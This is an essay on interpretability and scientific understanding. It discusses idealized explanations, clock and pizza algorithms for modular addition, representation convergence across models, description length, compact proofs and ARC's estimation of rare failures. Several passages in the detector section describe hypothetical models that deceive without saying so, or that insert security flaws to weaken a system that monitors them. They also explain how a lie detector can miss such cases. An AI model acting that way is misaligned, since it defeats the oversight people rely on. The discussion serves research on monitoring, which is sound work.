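Philosophers who connect understanding with use partly support the practical view. *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) holds that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. Scientists must find the theory intelligible, but it doesn't have to be true. Whether they find it intelligible depends partly on their skills, and *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) adds that the theories that qualify can change over time. A circuit diagram that baffles people today might therefore let a better-trained generation understand the network.

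But de Regt asks for more than successful prediction. According to Beisbart, he thinks an explanation must rest on an intelligible theory, fit the data and be consistent. A person who reads a number off a detector has a prediction but no theory to reason with. De Regt's view therefore supports explanations at any level, provided people can use them skilfully, but gives much less support to tools that work for unknown reasons.

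### Explanations that are false in places

A higher-level explanation nearly always leaves out or misstates some detail. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that this needn't prevent understanding, because science relies on idealizations that are strictly false. The review of Elgin's book *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers treating planets as points with no size. This works very well for the Earth's path around the Sun but badly for a low satellite, whose orbit the Earth's bulging equator can turn by several degrees a day. The philosopher of science Angela Potochnik similarly argues that idealizations help people with limited minds see causal patterns in a complicated world.

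A trained version of the counting network would probably need an idealization too, since training rarely produces round numbers. Suppose it computes

z = 1.03·x1 + 0.98·x2

y = relu(z) − 2·relu(z − 1)

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 0.98, 0.97 and −0.01. The statement "It counts the inputs that are on" is now strictly false, because z is 1.03 when only one of the inputs is on and 0.98 when only the other is. We can still use it to explain why the network behaves almost exactly like XOR and to predict what would happen if someone changed the −2.

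Defenders of truth can reasonably reply that z always stays within 0.03 of the count, a claim that is true and explains the outputs just as well. Some philosophers argue more generally that only the true parts of an idealization contribute to understanding, while the false parts make it convenient. Others allow false claims at the edges of an explanation but not at its centre. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, thinks those who put truth first have several plausible answers to Elgin. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review in *Mind*, argues that Elgin's main argument fails.

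Elgin doesn't accept just any convenient falsehood, either. According to *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, the regularities a model reveals are real, though many appear only under idealizing assumptions. So both sides agree that a good explanation has to get something right about its subject.

For large networks, usually nobody knows the equivalent of the 0.03. Nanda and colleagues are willing to "ignore/bound" the messy heuristics, but a researcher who ignores them can't say when the simple account will fail, even if it is useful, while one who bounds them can make a true claim about how far it might be wrong.

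### A detector without a reason, and a reason without a use

A hypothetical detector reads a model's activations and warns when the model is about to write code with a hidden security flaw. It is right 99% of the time in a large test, but nobody knows what it responds to. ARC's account of its smallest network, by contrast, explains why the network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. But if nobody uses this network for anything, the account doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

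| Account | The detector | The explanation nobody can act on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict practical view | understanding | not understanding |
| Nanda and colleagues | useful control or monitoring | possibly understanding, but a low priority |
| De Regt | not understanding, since it supplies no theory | understanding, if people can see what follows from it |
| Elgin | probably not understanding | understanding, even if it idealizes |
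| Hills | not understanding | understanding, if it is true and people can apply it to similar cases |

An explanation with no practical use can still support inferences. ARC's account lets its researchers work out the error rate from the weights. "The model hid the flaw because it is sly" might be true, but it doesn't support inferences like that, and a person who can derive nothing else from it doesn't understand much.

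If people who hold the strict practical view accept the detector as understanding, they lose a way of knowing when to trust it. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people without saying so. A second detector might respond to the deception itself and get the same score. The difference would matter as soon as models did more of their reasoning without writing it out, a change that worries Lindsey.

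Developers also can't tell from the detector how to respond. A model might write a security flaw because it misunderstood the task or because it was trying to weaken a system that monitors it. The flag would be the same in both cases, but better instructions might fix the first problem and probably wouldn't fix the second. Nanda uses a similar case to argue that developers won't respond properly unless someone can show what happened and why. Practical work therefore often needs explanations that the strict practical view treats as optional.

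The strict view would also have to count an exact copy of a network as an excellent explanation of it, since nothing predicts the network's behavior better. A defender of this view could add de Regt's condition, which rules out running the network to get the answer. But that condition is about what people can grasp, and the detector doesn't meet it either.

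## Do networks with different weights share one explanation?

An exact copy of a network also doesn't help explain a second network trained for the same job from different random starting weights. The two networks may have no weight values in common. If one explanation still covers both, that strongly supports explaining them above the level of weights. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when many different lower-level arrangements carry out the same higher-level process. Researchers can check whether this happens in neural networks.

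### Changes to the weights that change nothing else

The counting network gives the simplest case. With its middle units in the opposite order, it becomes

y = −2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) + relu(x1 + x2)

Each unit keeps its own bias and outgoing weight, so every output stays the same, but the list of nine numbers changes. A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings. ARC's network of 432 weights has only 16 neurons, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings.

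Doubling the weights into a relu unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the procedure unchanged. Any positive number c works as well as 2, because relu(cz) equals c·relu(z), as long as the engineer multiplies the unit's bias too. With 10, the counting network becomes

y = 0.1·relu(10·x1 + 10·x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

For the input (0, 1), the first middle unit's activation is now 10 instead of 1, and the smaller outgoing weight exactly cancels the difference. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore compute the same thing in the same way.

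This makes it misleading to compare networks weight by weight. Suppose an engineer averages the weights of the original counting network and the reordered one, which both compute XOR correctly. Each middle unit in the averaged network has a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5, so the network computes −relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5). This is correct only for (0, 0), since the output is −0.5 when exactly one input is on and −1.5 when both are.

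The running total that a language model's layers share allows even more freedom. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, note that an engineer could apply any reversible linear change, such as a rotation, to a layer's activations there and build the reverse change into the later layers without altering the model's behavior. The nonlinear function rules this out for neurons' activations. Because the running total can be changed this way, a direction's coordinates in it mean nothing on their own, but the effect of a push in that direction on each output stays the same.

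### Changes that alter the algorithm

Reordering the counting network's units and multiplying its weights by positive numbers cannot turn it into the comparing network, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1). Neither operation changes the sign of an incoming weight. The counting network's weights from the inputs to the middle layer are all positive, while two of the comparing network's are negative.

For inputs from 0 to 1, the two networks agree whenever at least one input is exactly 0 or 1, and disagree everywhere else. A tester who held one input at 0 or 1 and varied the other would never find a difference.

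An intervention can distinguish the two networks using only binary inputs. If an engineer switches off the second middle unit in each, the counting network is wrong only at (1, 1), where it outputs 2, and the comparing network is wrong only at (0, 1), where it outputs 0.

Whether two networks share an explanation therefore depends on how specific the explanation is. "Exactly one input is on" covers both networks if the inputs are binary. "Count, then correct" covers an infinite family of weights but not the comparing network. When two training runs produce different weights, researchers need to find out whether the difference is more like a reordering or a change from counting to comparing.

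### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is one of the best-studied tests of this question. It works like a clock, where 8 hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others reverse engineered small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had learned modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda's team found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations, and that for each frequency the network placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles.

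For sums that wrap around at 59, this "clock" algorithm goes as follows:

1. Place the inputs a and b on a circle at angles of 2πka/59 and 2πkb/59, where k is a whole number that sets the frequency.
2. Combine their coordinates by multiplication, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, to get the point at the sum of the two angles.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

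With one circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, almost as high as the right answer's 1. Several circles separate them much better, because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network whose main circles had k equal to 17, 3 and 44. Adding the clock scores for those three circles gives the right answer 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94.

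That network, however, did not use the clock algorithm. It took the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on each circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network could find the answer by working out which line the midpoint was nearest, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. This "pizza" algorithm requires only absolute values, not multiplication. Two relu units can supply an absolute value, just as the comparing network computes the absolute value of x1 − x2. The score for an answer c is

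|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor on the left is a weakness because it is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10. A network can overcome this by using several circles, because inputs that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

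Zhong and colleagues compared this network with a second one. The clock network had ordinary attention layers, while the pizza network had fixed attention that treated every position equally. Both were fully accurate, but their results differed on other tests.

| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the positions of a and b | 33% | 99% |
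| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and fixed attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some networks may have used both algorithms at once.

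Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the trained one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The cutoff for a clean circle was strict, but some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Training does not reliably lead to one tidy algorithm, even on a task this simple.

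### One algorithm or several?

Also in 2023, Bilal Chughtai and others proposed one algorithm to explain how networks do modular addition and related tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list into one. McCracken and colleagues say that later work refuted this claim. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and others studied networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found that the networks used a different method. An explanation that seems to unify several networks can be wrong about some of them.

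McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, but a network can do something similar with circles. When k is 17, numbers that are 7 apart sit next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds most strongly when the answer is 10 responds almost as strongly to 3 and 17. When k is 3, the neighbours of 10 are 30 and 49, and when k is 44 they are 6 and 14. Each circle gives an approximate clue, and only 10 fits all three well.

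This account makes predictions that could have failed. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus (the value at which sums wrap around). Clock networks, pizza networks and plain layered networks all followed this pattern. In plain networks of one to four layers, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved full accuracy. Transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

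Plain one-layer networks that don't learn their own positions for the input numbers are an exception. They use every available frequency (29 when sums wrap around at 59). Adding a layer or letting the network learn the positions sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general method for searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out one plan. The plan explains why a few frequencies are enough, but it leaves out the step that makes near-opposite inputs hard for a pizza network. In Woodward's terms, the choice between clock and pizza is irrelevant to why a few frequencies are enough but relevant to why near-opposite inputs are hard.

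In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), some of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) studied all the neurons for each frequency as a group, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, with representations of equivalent shape. This is good evidence that the networks have more in common than a comparison of individual neurons suggests. But Zhong and colleagues found large differences in how their two networks responded to changes, so an explanation of those responses still has to distinguish the two networks.

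Removing enough detail will make any two explanations agree. For example, "it adds numbers and wraps around at 59" is true of every successful network but explains almost nothing about how any of them works. A shared explanation is valuable when it also predicts something about what happens inside the networks, as the claim about frequencies does.

### Do large models come to represent the world in the same way?

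Researchers cannot yet analyze a whole large language model as thoroughly as they have analyzed these small networks. They more often compare large models' representations, meaning the activations that different inputs produce. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed that as networks grow, their representations become more similar and approach a shared statistical model of the world, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

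Since coordinates are arbitrary, researchers compare the relations between inputs. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs at once. A local measure compares an input's nearest neighbours in the two models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can inflate these scores. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this in 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model by shuffling which text went with which image and measuring how much similarity remained.

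The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a local measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are increasingly similar in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

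Networks can also be similar because they are built alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and the similarity did not extend to their reasoning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture type predicted CKA better than the training data or the company that made the model. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same things.

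A stronger test is to put one model's representation into another model and check whether that model can use it. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for factual recall in 12 language models. Suppose one model is completing "The capital of Germany is". The researchers take a second model's activations at the word "France", rotate and rescale them, and substitute them for the first model's activations at "Germany". If the transfer works, the first model answers "Paris".

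Across 20 pairs of models, this worked in a median of 41% of cases. Using the first model's own activations for "France" worked in 55%, and control methods such as random rotations worked in at most 2.2%. Rotating through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, which suggests that many models share a structure. Shared architecture can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained model has no facts to recall.

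For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tested it on other words. The rotated directions kept 92% of the steering effect that the best linear map achieved. They also took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that processes images. When they added the result to the second model's activations for a photo of a dog, that model reported an elephant.

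Rotations matter here because a general linear map can usually match any two sets of representations perfectly, even random ones, when there are more dimensions than examples. A rotation has much less freedom, and both Cheng and colleagues and Murphy and Brostow tested their rotations on words or facts they had not used to fit them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until it specifies what is being compared and which differences don't count.

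*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves a result for a different kind of network, one that learns by matching two observations of the same scene. Under certain conditions, separately trained networks of this kind learn the same representation up to a rotation. Training networks to predict the next token also leads towards a shared representation, but it took 42 times as many training samples to reach the same alignment.

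Cheng and colleagues transferred activations at a single word and did not compare neurons. Their method failed in more than half of cases, although replacing the activations with the model's own often failed too. Trask (2026) draws much larger conclusions from their result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, taking it to mean that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and suggesting that 99.99% of them may be copies.

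Similar representations don't guarantee similar algorithms. The clock and pizza networks both arrange numbers in circles but use the circles differently. Kim's argument about jade has less force if researchers have shown that the relevant states transfer between models, because an experiment on one model can then be evidence about another. They would have to show this separately for factual recall, caution and anything else they wanted to generalize about.

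### Why the implementation still matters

Many sets of weights may be able to carry out one algorithm, which would be an example of multiple realizability. McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that a higher-level kind, such as a belief, can't be identified with any one kind of physical state. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and should study the higher level without studying how anything implements it. McGrath and Russin think that inferring from multiple realizability that researchers can study the algorithm and ignore the weights confuses the two.

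Their chess example supports this. A set made of coconuts might give a newcomer no clue about which pieces are pawns, but the clue from a matching wooden set remains just as useful.

According to McGrath and Russin, both sides of an old debate mistakenly assume that if something is multiply realized, its implementation is irrelevant to studying it. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, in which case psychologists could ignore them. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that brain research had taught psychologists a great deal, and concluded from this that mental states are not multiply realized.

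Modular addition gives only modest support to ontological autonomy. The clock and pizza networks both use waves and circles, so they are much more alike than Fodor's different forms of money. But modular addition illustrates well why methodological autonomy doesn't follow. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem whenever the number at which sums wrap around had suitable factors. When they looked inside, they found that networks often used just one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that matched none, and that the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. This led them to the approximate version, which also covers primes such as 59. They could not have learned this from the networks' answers, which were correct either way.

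## How short can an explanation be and still be accurate?

The approximate account of modular addition covers both the clock and the pizza networks because it leaves out the step on which they differ. Omissions like this shorten an explanation but leave some of its predictions wrong or missing. By Rao's theorem, this is unavoidable for any explanation significantly simpler than the whole network. The useful questions are how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter, and which errors are acceptable.

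### Patterns with mistakes in them

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks when a pattern is really present in some data. His example is six pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which makes five black bars, and added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly perfect, describing the bars and listing the few dots that don't fit takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

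The bars can therefore be real even if the description gets many dots wrong. Suppose describing the bars takes 50 bits and a quarter of the dots don't fit. Listing the exceptions efficiently takes about 730 more, for a total of 780, which is less than 900. If half the dots don't fit, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and describing the bars only adds to the total.

Someone could name one of the pictures "F" and send just the letter, but the friend would need a code book to look up the name. A general code has to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so the names would need up to 900 bits too.

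Dennett also shows how much calculation a good description can save. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is enough to predict every later step. Yet someone could arrange a few trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised it could predict what the cells would do by working out a good chess move, instead of calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction could fail if the chess program played badly or if stray cells damaged the machine. Similarly, researchers with a network's weights know the exact rule but still want a quicker way to predict what the network will do.

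Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot with a simple rule and allows for frequent mistakes. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and bets with a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich, and Jones may earn more by placing more bets in the same time. Dennett thinks the choice between the two rules depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the bettors can put in, so neither has to be wrong about what is in the data.

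### Counting the bits

The trade-off between a short rule and an accurate one has a standard formula. If H is an explanation and D is the data it should explain, the total description length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and L(D|H) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. The best explanation by this standard is the one with the smallest total.

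Suppose a network gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers, with about as many of each. Listing them takes 10,000 bits. Now suppose a 200-bit rule predicts 99% of them. It takes about 13.3 bits to give the position of one mistake, or 1,329 bits for all 100, but the order of the list doesn't matter, and a code that takes advantage of this saves about 525 bits. For n answers and an error rate of p, the corrections take approximately

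n × [−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)]

which gives 808 bits here.

| Rule | Share of answers right | Bits for corrections | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 bits | 60% | 9,710 | 9,910 |
| 200 bits | 90% | 4,690 | 4,890 |
| 200 bits | 99% | 808 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 bits | 99.5% | 454 | 1,454 |

The rule that is right 90% of the time cuts the description roughly in half, so it captures a real pattern despite its 1,000 mistakes. The rule that is right 60% of the time also passes Dennett's test, but barely. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a pattern provides a good explanation.

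The 1,000-bit rule makes half as many mistakes as the best 200-bit rule, but its total is longer because the extra 800 bits prevent only 354 bits of corrections. With 100,000 answers, the longer rule has the shorter total, about 5,500 bits compared with about 8,300. How much detail belongs in an explanation therefore depends partly on how much behaviour it has to cover, which is a great deal for a language model that answers millions of people a day.

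### When one mistake matters more than the rest

These totals assume that yes and no are about equally common. If 99% of the answers were "no", the rule "always no" would also be right 99% of the time, and stating it takes hardly any bits. A 200-bit rule with the same accuracy would then be worthless, so a rule's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how accurate the best simple guess is.

Safety researchers often face an extreme version of this. Suppose "yes" means the model sent a customer's private data to a stranger, and this happened once in the 10,000 cases. The explanation "always no" is right 99.99% of the time, and correcting it takes about 15 bits. Correcting it would take just as many bits if "yes" meant the model had misspelled a word, because description length depends on how hard an error is to specify, not on how much harm it does.

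Counting bits can still help expose dangerous errors. If all 100 mistakes of the 99% rule occur when people write in Welsh, adding "except in Welsh" might take 50 bits and save 808. A researcher who wanted the shortest description would therefore have good reason to look for this pattern, as Brown looked for order in Jones's noise. But this works only if the data include some Welsh. If they don't, the rule makes no mistakes on them, so the shortest description will omit the exception and fail when someone writes in Welsh.

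### Fewer bits for a network's activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders. They treat an autoencoder as a way of sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts. One part is the dictionary of features, which the friend needs only once, and the other is a list for each token of which features are active and how strongly. The number of bits in each token's list is at most about

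(number of active features) × (bits for each strength + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

For one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a typical autoencoder uses 65 active features per token from a dictionary of 25,000. Identifying those features and giving the strength of each in 7 bits takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The recipient also needs the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. If each number takes 8 bits, the savings would equal the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, a tiny amount of text for a language model.

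A dictionary can also be too large. At the extreme, it could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. This is much like giving each of Dennett's pictures a name. The formula gives a description length of about 2,000 bits per token for this dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied two numbers that the formula adds. The typical autoencoder's description is shorter than either figure.

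Description length also helps with a problem caused by the usual penalty on active features, which rewards giving a common pair of features its own entry. Suppose features A and B are independent and each present 10% of the time, so both are present 1% of the time. Stating which of them are present takes an average of 0.94 bits with two entries, and 0.95 bits with separate entries for A alone, B alone and the pair. The extra entry isn't worth adding, even though it reduces the average number of active features. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, the three entries need only 0.69 bits, so the extra entry is worth adding. This gives Ayonrinde and colleagues a reason to accept some combined features and reject others.

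They tried the method on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that were equally accurate. Those with many active features had learned small spots, and those with very few had learned something close to whole digits. The shortest descriptions came from an autoencoder whose features looked like pen strokes, which different digits can share. This is a nice result because nobody had built strokes into the autoencoder, but it comes from very simple images.

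A short description may also be hard to read. Nina, an interpretability researcher, gives the example of minified JavaScript, which is shorter than the original code but much harder to follow because a program has removed the spaces and meaningful names. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that people should be able to understand each feature separately and combine the results. Without it, someone studying 25,000 features would have to consider over 300 million pairs.

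### What the missing part is worth

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, while the longer descriptions are exact. But if the missing 7% is spread evenly and has no pattern, restoring it to the original precision would take roughly 3,900 bits per token. That would bring the total to about 5,300 bits, close to the 5,376 for the plain list. On this rough calculation, nearly all the compression comes from ignoring the missing 7%.

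Despite the 93% figure, the variation that the reconstructions miss could still matter, because a small part of the variation might carry information that the model needs. Researchers can check by running the model with the reconstructions in place of its activations and measuring how much its loss rises. The rise often looks small as a percentage. But even large amounts of extra training reduce loss only slightly, so the amount of training compute the rise would undo is a more informative measure.

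Tigges and colleagues accepted a 2.9% increase in loss when they switched off the weakest neuron activations in a Qwen model. If each doubling of compute lowers loss by 3%, the simplified model would be about as good as one trained with half the compute. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions in place, performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Someone who understood every feature in that autoencoder would therefore have understood a considerably weaker model than GPT-4.

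These measurements are still averages over ordinary text. They show how much ability has gone missing overall but not which abilities.

### Proofs that use an explanation

One way to avoid relying on average results is to prove something about every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by checking them all. The program that does this is short but takes a long time to run. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to carry it out, so this proof counts as long.

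Understanding the networks makes shorter proofs possible. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying its attention by about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on mixtures of those inputs, so they could check far fewer cases. To shorten the proofs further, they replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and bounded the errors these could cause.

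| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two effects | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the path that bypasses attention, with a very crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

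With a good explanation, a proof can be about four million times shorter while the accuracy it guarantees falls by less than five percentage points. The guarantee falls much further for the shortest proofs. The networks themselves are just as accurate, but a proof has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part could do, and the explanation leaves out enough that the worst case is quite bad.

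For proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be better when the explanation described the network more faithfully. Many of the proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number. In networks where this was closer to the truth, the same kind of proof guaranteed a higher accuracy. The gap between the guaranteed and real accuracy is therefore a fair test of an explanation, and a stricter one than asking people whether it sounds right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations found by other methods.

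Scaling this up to large networks will be hard because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Once they had described the main pattern in a set of weights, the remainder was small and seemed to have no order. Such remainders usually cancel partly, but nobody could give a short reason why they must. Suppose a result depends on 100 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. The problem gets worse when errors pass through successive multiplications. In one case, Gross and colleagues' bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

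This is a problem for anyone who wants certainty, but it isn't a good reason to think the explanation is wrong. Physicists rely on the gas law even though a few arrangements of the molecules would violate it. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with well-founded estimates of the typical case.

### An estimate that should beat testing

The Alignment Research Center, which helped fund the work on compact proofs, has built its research around estimates of this kind. A simple example shows how to calculate a network's average output from its weights. Suppose a unit computes relu(3·x1 + 4·x2), where the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3·x1 + 4·x2 also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². The unit's average output is therefore 5/√(2π),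 or about 1.99. Estimating that average by running the unit on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) turns this comparison into a general standard, the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. The principle is a conjecture that for every kind of network there is an estimation method that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The method must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure without relying on the assumption that untested inputs will give the same results as tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

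An explanation could satisfy a careless version of the principle by stating the average. ARC prevents this by requiring good estimates across a random choice of related questions, whose answers wouldn't all fit in the explanation. Similarly, Dennett deals with named pictures by requiring a code that works for all of them.

The explanation can be as long as the network itself, and Neyman expects that people may be unable to read it. ARC therefore gives up the kind of brevity that Lillicrap and Kording thought understanding requires. Instead, it requires the explanation to make calculation efficient, so that a computer can use it to answer questions that would otherwise take far too many tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how bold the conjecture is by noting that, if it is true, it would be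 possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, which resembles the two-part code. It adds the bits of surprising information in an explanation to any surprise that remains about the network's performance. ARC says it fully understands a network when this total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select the weights. The explanation of its ten-weight network needs about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for which of two quantities is larger in each of four regions, and 22 for two near-exact matches. The weights themselves take 320 bits, at 32 bits each. Checking one region at a time would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the explanation would soon be far longer than the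 weights.

### Why the target is rare failures

Sampling works well for common behaviour but very badly when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. A developer who tests it on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters.

Neyman describes how an explanation could do better than sampling. Suppose researchers discover that a disaster happens only when three conditions hold at once, that the conditions are independent, and that each holds one time in a million. They can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about a million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, emphasises that researchers could make such an estimate without a single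 example of the disaster. They could then train the model to lower the estimate.

The forum post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that someone who always guesses zero for a rare event will have a tiny error. For the one-in-a-million disaster, the squared error of that guess is 10⁻¹², while the expected squared error from 10,000 samples is 10⁻¹⁰. Guessing zero therefore scores a hundred times better than sampling, although the person guessing has learned nothing about the model. To judge how well a method estimates the probability of a rare event, researchers have to compare its error with the probability itself.

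### Results up to late 2026

Wu and colleagues met the standard for one kind of network, wide layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the weights change it, without running the network on any input. It tracks each unit's average and variance, how pairs of units vary together, and, in the longer versions, some more complicated ways the activations differ from bell curves.

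A version of the method is provably faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the number of layers is fixed and the user wants a fairly precise answer. The proof covers smooth polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used relu. With 256 units in each layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two middle layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code yet.

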